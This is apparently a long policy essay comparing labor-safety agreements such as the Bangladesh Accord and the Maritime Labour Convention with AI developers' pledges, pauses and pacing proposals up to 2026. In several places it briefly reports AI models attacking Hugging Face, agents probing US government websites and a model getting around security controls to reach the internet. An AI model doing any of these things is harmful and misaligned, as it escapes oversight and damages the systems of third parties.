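A ship covered by the Maritime Labour Convention can still have poor conditions on board. In a joint release carried in Lokmat Times' *Maritime Labour Convention at 20*, the ILO and the International Maritime Organization credit the convention with reducing unfair competition from substandard ships, though the ILO is judging its own treaty. For the same anniversary, the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List (2026) listed as problems uneven enforcement, gaps in core protections, major countries that have not ratified and governments that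 may be tiring of amendments. Owners abandoned the crews of about 300 ships in 2024, more than twice as many as the year before. Port inspectors can hold a ship until its owner pays the crew, but this gives them little power over an owner who has already abandoned the ship.

### Bigger quotas for better factories in Cambodia

Until the end of 2004, the United States limited clothing imports from many countries. In January 1999 it signed a three-year agreement with Cambodia, which it later extended until the quota system ended. Under the agreement, Cambodia's quota could grow by up to an extra 14% a year if its government supported the enforcement of the country's labor code and international core labor standards, according to the ILO's *First Synthesis Report on the Working Conditions Situation in Cambodia's Garment Sector* (2001). ILO inspectors visited the factories and reported on them.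 Every other clothing exporter was outside the agreement, and most could compete by using lower labor standards.

The reward went to the country, so each factory had a reason to leave the improvements to others. Suppose 200 factories each receive a bonus of 20 if all comply, and complying costs each factory 5. If the bonus shrinks in proportion to the number that don't comply, one factory's compliance raises its own bonus by only 20/200, or 0.1. That factory would be 4.9 better off not complying, although every factory would be 15 better off if all complied than if none did.

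The Cambodian government solved this free-rider problem by allowing only factories that took part in the inspections to export to the United States under the quota. Polaski (2005) judged in *Combining global and local forces* that the scheme depended on both ILO monitoring and government action to stop some producers from free-riding on others' improvements. Members of an AI agreement would face the same problem if a government rewarded the whole group, for example with an antitrust exemption, but let each company decide how far to comply.

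The United States did not grant the bonus automatically. It first concluded that the factories did not comply well enough, then later granted 9% for 2000. The garment workforce more than tripled between 1998 and 2004, to about 270,000, though a new low-wage exporter might have grown quickly without the bonus.

The quota system ended on January 1, 2005, and Cambodia's reward ended with it. The other parts of the arrangement continued. Carnegie Endowment's *Promoting Cambodia's Competitiveness in Post-MFA World* (2005) lists them as the ILO monitoring program and the government's commitment that all factories would participate, and notes that buyers were interested in labor compliance as well as price and speed. Cambodia's clothing exports to the United States rose in 2005, when several other small exporters were losing ground to China. But the United States soon put new limits on many Chinese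 garments, which lasted until the end of 2008, so those limits protected Cambodia as well as its good reputation.

The inspectors' records show that factories kept improving after 2005 and mostly did not slip back. But the improvement slowed after the program stopped naming factories in its public reports at the end of 2006. Factories that sold to well-known brands complied better than others. Publicity seems to have replaced some of the pressure from the quotas, but only where buyers cared about it.

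Stanford Law School and the Worker Rights Consortium's *Monitoring in the Dark* is much more critical of the program's record after the quotas ended. It describes continuing safety violations and child labor, and objects to the program's secrecy. The program resumed naming factories in 2014, and in 2015 Human Rights Watch still considered it an important independent monitor. Inspections can evidently continue after the incentive they were designed for is gone, but they achieve less once nobody has to act on the results.

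The agreement also rested on a very unequal relationship. Hecker's *A Lesson from the East* describes international labor rights as a system in which the big economies force weaker states into subservience. Cambodia could hardly have offered the United States a similar deal about American factories. Two governments of roughly equal strength, such as the United States and China, would each want to inspect the other.

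### The Bangladesh Accord

On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,130 people, most of them garment workers. Inspectors had seen cracks in the walls the day before. Within weeks, about 40 clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions.

The members were the buyers, and the factories were their suppliers. The Accord's engineers inspected the buildings and published their findings. If a factory refused to make repairs, every member had to stop buying from it. Members also had to pay their suppliers enough to afford the repairs.

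The more companies joined, the more business a factory stood to lose by refusing repairs. Suppose a factory earns $500,000 a year and needs repairs that cost $300,000. If members buy 60% of its output, refusing costs it $300,000 a year, so the repairs pay for themselves in a year. If members buy 10%, refusing costs $50,000 a year and the repairs take six years to pay off, so an owner with other customers might well refuse.

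The unions could enforce the brands' own obligations through binding arbitration. They brought two cases before a tribunal in The Hague in 2016, and both ended in settlements. In one, a brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs in more than 150 factories. An AI developer that broke a similar contract could face a tribunal, so its competitors would not have to punish it by starting a race.

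Gap, Walmart and other mostly North American companies did not want to give unions the power to take them to arbitration. In July 2013 they formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which they ran themselves and which gave unions no such power. The Alliance also inspected factories, published the results and cut off factories that refused repairs.

The two schemes did about equally well on repairs. The Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of the necessary repairs when it closed at the end of 2018. The Accord's figure was about 85% that spring, across more than twice as many factories. The Accord's first five years produced over 100,000 safety improvements in 1,500 factories, according to the Indian Textile Journal. Both groups consisted of large buyers that could take their orders elsewhere, which may have persuaded the factories. *Thirteen years on*, by IndustriALL,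 one of the union federations that negotiated the Accord, argues that binding agreements deliver results where voluntary codes do not, but the Alliance's repair record doesn't support that.

The Accord's binding contract seems to have mattered more for how long the agreement lasted. The Alliance closed after its planned five years, while the Accord's members renewed theirs repeatedly. The figures come from the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement* and its 2026 announcements.

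| Agreement | Brands that had signed |
|---|---|
| 2013 Accord, at the start | About 40 |
| 2013 Accord, July 2015 | 220 |
| 2018 Accord | Over 190 |
| 2021 International Accord, first year | Over 175 |
| 2023 International Accord, September 2026 | 300 |

None of the renewals was easy. A factory owner sued, and in 2018 a Bangladeshi court ordered the Accord to close its office in the country. In 2019 the Supreme Court let it stay for another 281 working days on condition that it hand its work to a local body. This body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in June 2020, with factory owners, brands and unions each holding a third of its board seats.

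The unions then worried that the brands would let their binding obligations lapse and leave everything to the council, as FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord extended by three months* reported in 2021. But Rubana Huq, a director of the factory owners' association, said the industry wanted every brand to sign, according to Eastern Eye's *Retailers, unions agree to extend Bangladesh workers safety accord by 3 months*. More brands would probably have signed a weaker agreement, the same trade-off Nordhaus found between demanding and moderate climate clubs. The brands and unions kept the binding version. In a statement printed by Textile Focus, the labor groups that witnessed the deal said it kept the brands' commitments legally enforceable and preserved the duty to drop unsafe factories.

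Membership then recovered. In September 2026 the International Accord, as the agreement is now called, announced that it had reached 300 signatories, more than any earlier version had. Its members buy from over 2,000 factories in Bangladesh and Pakistan that employ over 3.4 million workers.

The repairs are still unfinished after thirteen years, even though the scheme can cut off a factory's customers. IndustriALL counted over 48,000 inspections by April 2026 and put the share of completed repairs at 81%, lower than in 2018. The two figures do not cover the same factories and hazards, because new factories have joined and inspectors keep finding new problems. But International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026) appears alongside an April statement that hundreds of factories had yet to fix all the hazards inspectors had identified. Members may be slow to cut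 off a factory because doing so also disrupts their own supply and puts the workers out of a job.

Factories that don't supply the Accord's members remain outside it. At least 16 people died in a fire at a garment factory and a chemical warehouse in the Mirpur district of Dhaka in October 2025, and as far as the Accord knew, none of its members bought from either business. Some brands also accept the Accord in one country and refuse it in another. When the members extended the Pakistan program early in 2026, IndustriALL complained that four brands sourcing there, including Hugo Boss and LPP, did not intend to sign.

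Members also disagree about how much the agreement should cover. In November 2025 the Accord announced that workers would be able to use its complaints system for pay, overtime and other matters besides safety, but by February 2026 it had put the expansion on hold. The current agreement for Bangladesh runs until December 31, 2026, and the brands and unions spent part of the year preparing to negotiate its renewal. The overall framework renews automatically for three more years unless the brands act to end it, whereas the Alliance ended on its own.

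### What the four agreements share

| Agreement | Members | Outsiders | Inspection | Cost of refusing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern convention | 7 countries in 1906, 24 by 1923 | The United States, until it passed its own tax | Each government tests matches | Loss of the members' markets | The disease largely disappeared |
| Maritime Labour Convention | 30 countries in 2012, 112 in 2026 | The United States and others | Countries of registration and ports | Detention in port | Over 96% of tonnage covered |
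| US–Cambodia agreement | 2 governments | Other clothing exporters | ILO | No quota increase for the country, no quota exports for the factory | Improvements mostly outlasted the quotas |
| Bangladesh Accord | About 40 brands in 2013, 300 in 2026 | Other brands and their factories | Independent engineers | Arbitration for brands, lost orders for factories | 81% of repairs complete |

In every case, the members controlled something that others wanted: a national market, a port, an import quota or a stream of orders. The Hours Convention gave its members no comparable leverage. France and Italy could shorten the working week, but they had not agreed to keep out goods from countries with longer hours.

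Because of that control, outsiders could not easily take away what members had gained, so members could start before everyone joined. Seven countries were enough to begin the agreement on matches, and 40 brands were enough to begin the one on factories. Only the Maritime Labour Convention needed many ratifications to take effect, and its members' port inspections also covered ships from countries that had not ratified it.

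The standards were also fairly cheap to meet, or became so. Match manufacturers had a substitute for white phosphorus and could get a license to make it. Cambodia promised to enforce laws it had already passed. Many shipowners and factories met the standard before anyone inspected them, and they stood to gain if competitors who fell short had to meet it too. British match manufacturers asked for the import ban themselves, and the international shipowners' association now celebrates the Maritime Labour Convention together with the unions.

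Compliance with these agreements was easier to check than compliance with a limit on training runs would be. A laboratory can test a match, and an engineer can return to a factory to see whether it has installed a fire door. Neither check requires information that the owner has a good commercial reason to hide. Only the Bern convention had no independent inspectors, and matches were the only one of the four products that could be tested at the border.

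### Whether the agreements caused the improvement

The match convention probably gets more credit than it deserves. Denmark had banned white phosphorus in 1874, Switzerland in 1898 and the Netherlands in 1901, and Germany passed a law in 1903, so most of the first signatories were promising to do what they had already decided to do. The United States acted against white phosphorus without joining the convention. But British manufacturers accepted a ban only if imports were banned too, and Norwegian and Swedish factories kept exporting matches that could not be sold at home. The convention probably helped mainly by closing export markets one after another, until it was no longer worth making a separate, dangerous product for the remaining countries.

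For ships, the evidence that outsiders adjusted is good and includes the American inspections, but the evidence on how much crews' lives improved is weak. The Cambodian records are better because they cover repeated inspections of the same factories. They still can't show what those factories would have done without the program, because wages, buyers and the economy all changed over the same years.

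Bangladesh offers the closest comparison between a binding scheme and a voluntary one, because the Accord and the Alliance started a few months apart in the same industry. Their similar repair rates suggest that inspection and the threat of lost orders led to most of the repairs. This evidence is limited, though, because companies chose which scheme to join, each scheme measured its own progress, and the Alliance's members knew that journalists and unions would compare them with the Accord. A voluntary scheme might do worse without a binding one to be compared with.

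These four cases should also be applied to AI with caution because members kept the main benefit of their own restraint whatever outsiders did. Swiss workers were safe from phosphorus even if Japan went on making the old matches, and repairs to a factory in Dhaka protected its workers even if neighboring factories stayed unsafe. Outsiders threatened the members' sales, and control over access to a market or a port was enough to protect those. If the danger from AI depends mainly on the most capable model anywhere, an outsider can remove the safety that members gained from restraint, even if it never sells anything to them.

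### What would replace the port

Governments could copy the match convention by refusing to let a developer sell AI services in their countries unless it kept to the agreed limits. This would have little effect on a developer that didn't need their markets. Governments would also need to know which products to keep out. Customs officers can test a match, but testing a finished model reveals little about how fast its developer trained it or what the developer did with it before selling it. Instead, as with the American certificates for matches, the exporting country's government or an evaluator that both sides trust could vouch for how the product was made. Whoever did so would need access to the developer.

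The nearest equivalent to a port is the supply of advanced chips, which governments already restrict for other reasons. Ships have to return to port regularly, whereas a developer can use the chips it already has for years. A government could still make new chips, repairs and access to rented computing power conditional on inspections. It could also reward developers that passed by letting them buy more chips, as the United States did with Cambodia's quota. Each developer would have to be rewarded separately, or they would free-ride on one another. Extra chips are also an odd reward for restraint, since they make the next race faster.

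Like other companies, the Accord's members had no ports or customs officers, but they could enforce its terms through their purchase orders. AI developers do not buy from one another the way brands buy from factories, so they could not copy the arrangement directly. Companies that rent out data centers and large businesses that pay for AI services are best placed to do so. They could write limits and inspections into their contracts and agree to drop a developer that refused. But some of the biggest owners of data centers, such as Google, also build frontier models, and competitors that jointly refuse to deal with a company risk an antitrust suit.

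Several features of these agreements need no control over outsiders. Developers could license safety techniques to each other at a nominal price, as the British match manufacturers did with their patents. They could also accept a minimum term before anyone may leave, have inspectors publish their findings by company name, and give someone other than a competitor the right to take a member to arbitration. In Bangladesh, unions had that right and a reason to use it, because their members worked in the buildings. An AI agreement would need a party with a similar interest in enforcing it. Developers' staff are one possibility, since they would be among the first to know of a breach, though they also depend on their employer for their pay.

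## What AI developers have pledged and done

Since 2023, AI developers have signed several joint pledges and published many individual promises. Nobody outside the companies can take a signatory to arbitration, as unions in Bangladesh could, so each company has mostly judged for itself whether it kept its promises.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading developer paused. Elon Musk signed the letter, then launched the AI company xAI that July. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the risks of later ones.

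Also in July 2023, the White House persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, to make eight voluntary commitments. Nine more companies joined later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting trained parameters from theft and helping people recognize AI-generated content. None limited how fast a company could develop new models.

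Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The average for protecting trained parameters was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A company that protected its models well but didn't disclose it would score zero, so these figures probably understate what the companies did, though they do show how little an outsider could confirm.

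The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen competing companies from several countries signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, came closer to restraint. Each company promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company set its own threshold and decided for itself whether a model had crossed it.

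Twelve companies published frontier safety policies. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded them against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Companies generally did not specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, which was one of the most common gaps and the most important for restraint.

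Companies and outsiders also disagreed about what the companies had promised. Google launched its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published safety details only weeks later. That August, 60 British members of Parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them, and nobody had the job of settling the dispute.

### Chinese developers' pledges

The Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was among the original signatories in Seoul. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed commitments drawn up by a government-backed industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data, be more open about risks and support research on the dangers of advanced AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment noted in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with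 Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that these commitments were similar to Western pledges. Like the White House commitments, the Chinese ones did not specify a point at which companies would have to stop.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, went further in July 2025 by publishing a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI. The framework sets "red lines" for intolerable risk and "yellow lines" for early warning. It is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the Western companies' policies, but the laboratory cannot commit the companies that build China's strongest models to it.

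Chinese companies have scored poorly in safety comparisons. In its July 2025 AI safety index, the Future of Life Institute gave Zhipu and DeepSeek an F, Meta and xAI a D, and Anthropic the highest grade, a C+. The index relies heavily on what companies publish about themselves, which is less customary in China. Chinese companies must pass government security assessments before they offer chatbots to the public. These assessments focus more on illegal content than on loss of control, but unlike the voluntary pledges, they are binding.

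### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic published the first Seoul-type policy in September 2023. The company promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards had not kept up. The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly scaling up AI, and Anthropic would use it only in consultation with governments.

In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If any other developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

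Two competitors adopted similar exceptions within months. In February 2025 Google wrote that following its own protocols "may depend on" whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April OpenAI wrote that if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." Meta's February 2025 policy also made its limits depend on rivals. It counted a model as too dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a rival's equally dangerous release could make Meta's own model acceptable under the policy.

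In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop development whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, according to Time's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Under the new rule, it would delay development only if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

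The reasoning behind these clauses is that if a dangerous model is already available, one more adds little danger. This is true for some kinds of misuse, since an attacker needs only one source of help, but it applies less to loss of control, because each company's unreleased models can cause harm separately.

The clauses also make every company's restraint depend on the least careful developer. If each of five rivals independently has a 10% chance in a given year of releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With ten rivals it is 65%. A developer that publishes its trained parameters could trigger every clause at once, because nobody can add safeguards to copies that others already hold.

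OpenAI's version limits the damage somewhat by setting conditions. Before relaxing a safeguard, the company would confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the danger, and stay more protective than the rival. The Sugar Institute set similar conditions for members that wanted to match an outsider's terms. Google's February 2025 policy has no such conditions.

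Under a California law in force since January 2026, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published safety policy. Breaking such a policy previously carried no penalty. A company can still avoid a fine by using an exception already in its policy or by rewriting the policy, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Some promises to stop have survived, but who decides when they apply remains a problem. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" risk tier in its policy, until it has better controls. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that several outside experts thought the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models may have reached that tier. OpenAI had not confirmed whether it did. The company shut the model down, restricted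 access to it, and later paused some training, so it may have done much of what the pledge required without accepting that the pledge applied.

### From the June statement to the White House

In June 2026, four months after loosening its policy, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It did not say which companies or how many, so it would be hard for anyone to show that the condition had been met. When France conditionally ratified the Hours Convention, by contrast, it named the two countries it was waiting for.

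The *Pacing the Frontier* letter followed in late July. Its signatories asked for the tools that a later slowdown would need, but did not ask any company to slow down. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of safety and alignment. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Nolan quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories and said they wanted the option of a slowdown, not a pause.

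By early September, some of the same people wanted more than the option to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI then called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

On September 12, an hour after Amodei published his essay, Musk wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and in the evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of the replies that Berkowitz quotes contains a speed, a date or a condition. The most concrete one came from Altman, who said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario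 Amodei's call to slow down*).

Late that night David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier development without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". This was a reasonable test of sincerity, but it became awkward to pass six days later, when four consumers sued the companies for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Any restraint the companies arranged together would strengthen that case. Only a company that decided independently to slow down could satisfy both Sacks and the plaintiffs, and slowing down that way is the most expensive option.

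President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On September 29 he brought OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Musk's company and Nvidia to the White House to sign the Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks credited Trump's leadership for companies "accepting responsibility".

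In December, the six companies in the accord agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These are the first deadlines that all the leading American developers have accepted together. They concern how companies supervise their work, so a developer could meet both while training models as fast as it liked.

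Nvidia sells chips to most of the other signatories, but it took on the same duties as its customers. It could have strengthened the accord by promising to supply only developers that passed an audit. That would have given the accord a means of enforcement, much as ports enforce the Maritime Labour Convention.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

OpenAI was the first to stop training. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models. In this stage of training, a model improves by getting rewards for successful attempts at tasks. The pause lasted two weeks, according to SmarterX, a company that trains businesses to use AI. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, noted that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behavior. The monitoring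 uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches.

OpenAI paused training again on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI added that it expected to have to pause again as AI developed. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, connects the September pause to an internal model that got around security controls to reach the internet.

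These pauses are the clearest cases of a frontier developer halting work on its strongest models, and OpenAI did not wait for its rivals or the government. This partly answers Sacks. But each pause followed an accident, and OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough to resume. A company might have stopped after an accident even if it had no interest in pacing, as an airline grounds a plane after an engine fire. Pausing training also didn't stop OpenAI from selling what it already had. Basu reports that four days after the September pause, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

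Amodei said that no security incident had caused Anthropic's measures of November 30. The company will extend its pretraining delay, already at least six weeks, if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Its pause in general releases has delayed some launches. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to safety and security, and more than 100 others, including several senior research leads, were moving, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

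The staff transfers may matter as much as the delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, danger depends on how far the frontier is ahead of safety, so moving a researcher from frontier work to safety work narrows the gap by both slowing the frontier and speeding up safety. A transfer is also harder to reverse quietly than a pause in releases, because colleagues notice who works on what.

The six-week delay is long for this industry. It would use up almost half the lead of a developer three months ahead of its nearest American rival. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for eleven days, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's price can reflect many things, but the rise is at least some evidence against the idea that shareholders punish any company that slows down.

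### How much a 14-day wait slows development

Anthropic's third measure was the 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model in research on later ones. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially.

A developer does not stop working during the wait, because it can keep using its older models. The loss therefore depends on how much better the new one is. If research goes r times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of w days sets the developer back by

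w × (1 − 1/r) days.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly with the help of AI. If three new models in a year had contributed equally to that doubling, each would have made research about 1.26 times as fast. The table shows how much time a developer loses per model with an effect of that size and with a much larger one.

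| Research speed with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 times as fast | 3 days | 12 days | 19 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Five times as fast | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

At the slowest of these rates, Anthropic would lose about nine days in total by releasing three models a year under the 14-day rule. The longer waits would set it back five to eight weeks. The rule therefore has little effect now, and the six-week delay is a bigger sacrifice than several years of the rule would be. The rule is meant for a situation in which AI dramatically speeds up research, and it would matter more then. Even in that case, each wait could set Anthropic back by no more than its own length per model, though models might arrive more often.

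A company can sincerely want a 60-day wait for everyone and accept only 14 days for itself. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, slowing down alone reduces a firm's profit growth by twice as much as slowing down together. Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time, according to Reuters, but Amodei has set no date for this and no condition, such as a rival adopting the same rule.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

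The other three leading developers have mostly endorsed what OpenAI and Anthropic did. Hassabis backed pacing in September, and Google signed the White House Accord. But on November 29, the day before Anthropic introduced its wait, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin. Anthropic was trying to slow that practice, which Google presented as an achievement.

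Meta's chief scientist signed the July letter and Meta signed the accord, but its chief executive was not one of the four leaders who spoke on September 12. Musk did speak, and Berkowitz describes his reply as a shock because he had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. However, Musk had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter in 2023, a discouraging example because he launched xAI four months later. Lotz named only OpenAI and Anthropic when she described the training delays that developers had announced by November 30.

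If the known slowdowns are the only ones, two of the five leading American developers have given up some speed, while Google, Meta and SpaceXAI have given up none. Those three would then be like firms outside a cartel, even though they have signed the same statements as the two that slowed down.

### OpenAI's proposal for a common limit

On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that all frontier laboratories accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present the limits as a way to keep building smarter AI without losing human control. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold.

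They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. An evaluator could run the same secret text through every company's models and compare the results within hours. A limit on perplexity would therefore be much easier to check than a limit on assessed risk. Pachocki has already published OpenAI's scores.

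A serious weakness of a perplexity limit is that a company could keep to it and still make its models far more capable through reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI paused in the summer. Reinforcement learning makes models better at long tasks without making them better at predicting ordinary text, and can make them worse at it. Members would probably compete on this kind of training, as the naval powers did on cruisers.

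Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, more bluntly called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a fair description of the current text, but any later agreement would need a common unit of measurement. The companies have been discussing terms for some time. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had described to employees three proposals the industry had considered.

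### The case that this is too little

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had taken Amodei's September essay as an offer to slow down to about 50, and thinks the 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85. He calculates that if the point of no return were six generations of models away, the wait would delay reaching it by 6 × 14 = 84 days. This assumes no progress during the wait. If each model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be 42 days by the formula above.

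His main objection is moral. He argues that a company that believes it may be on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. He belongs to a camp that calls its position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, defended it in replies.

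Whether a laboratory would delay anything by stopping alone depends on where the danger comes from. As in Gan's scenario, one laboratory that holds back lowers the risk if each laboratory adds its own danger, but changes nothing if only the most capable model matters. Häggström's principle is persuasive in the first case. In the second, a company that stops alone has to rely on the other half of the slogan and hope that governments would be alarmed enough to act when a frontier developer shut down. That might well happen, but no frontier developer has tried it.

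Amodei answers that stopping is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Unlike the June statement, this promise is unconditional, but only Anthropic can decide when its belief has changed.

### Whether unilateral steps draw others along

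Amodei also argues that a company that acts first can start what he calls a "Race to the Top". When it adopts a responsible practice, competitors can copy the technique, and customers, journalists and potential recruits put pressure on them to match it. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always soon became much more interested in the practice.

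The spread of outside evaluation is the best evidence that one developer's commitment can lead others to follow. Anthropic committed to outside evaluators on its own on September 12, and OpenAI said the same day that it would do likewise. By the end of the month, six companies had signed an accord that included outside evaluation, and by December they had a deadline for hiring auditors. Anthropic's step was probably not the only cause, since the summer's accidents had already alarmed Washington. Later commitments can also be weaker than the first, as Mowshowitz found when OpenAI signed its agreements with assessors in November.

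Safety policies spread in much the same way, and companies evidently copy each other's loopholes as readily as their safeguards. Anthropic published the first policy in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, just before companies at the Seoul summit promised to write their own. In October 2024, Anthropic added an exception that could let it relax its safeguards if a rival acted recklessly, and Google and OpenAI added similar exceptions within six months.

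The measures that have spread so far have also required little sacrifice. A developer gives up some privacy and staff time to work with an evaluator, whereas a long wait or a delayed training run takes away part of its lead. The Race to the Top works through hiring and reputation, so a competitor would copy a real slowdown only if those benefits were worth more than several weeks of progress. The 14-day wait was only days old in early December, too recent to judge whether other developers will adopt it.

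Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic can influence its rivals' safety practices but objects to the side effects. Amodei concedes that his company has more influence on others when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race in capability as well as in safety. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He also notes that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still lead on safety from second place.

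### Agreements and parallel promises

Most of these pledges are promises that companies made in parallel. Even when companies signed a common text, none agreed to slow down in exchange for another doing so. The table shows what each pledge would need to become a working restraint agreement.

| Pledge | Form | Limit on development | Monitor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Common list of promises | None | None | None |
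| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Common text | Each company's own threshold | Mostly the company itself | None |
| Chinese commitments, 2024 | Common text | None | No independent one | None |
| Company safety policies | Separate promises | Each company's own, some with exceptions for rivals | Mostly the company itself | Fines in California |
| Anthropic's June statement, 2026 | One company's conditional promise | Unspecified slowdown if others slow | None named | None |
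| Leaders' statements, September 2026 | Parallel statements | No figure | Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | None |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Common text | None | Auditors due by December 31 | "Morally binding" |
| Anthropic's measures, November 2026 | One company's decision | 14 days, and at least six weeks | METR's team has the access to check | None |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Invitation to rivals | Thresholds without numbers | Not specified | Not specified |

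The Seoul commitments come closest to a restraint agreement, because the signatories promised to stop under some circumstances. But each of the sixteen companies had its own threshold, so none could accuse another of breaking a shared rule. The accord, by contrast, will let auditors inspect all the leading American developers. It has no agreed limit on the speed of development, however, so the auditors will have no violation of such a limit to report.

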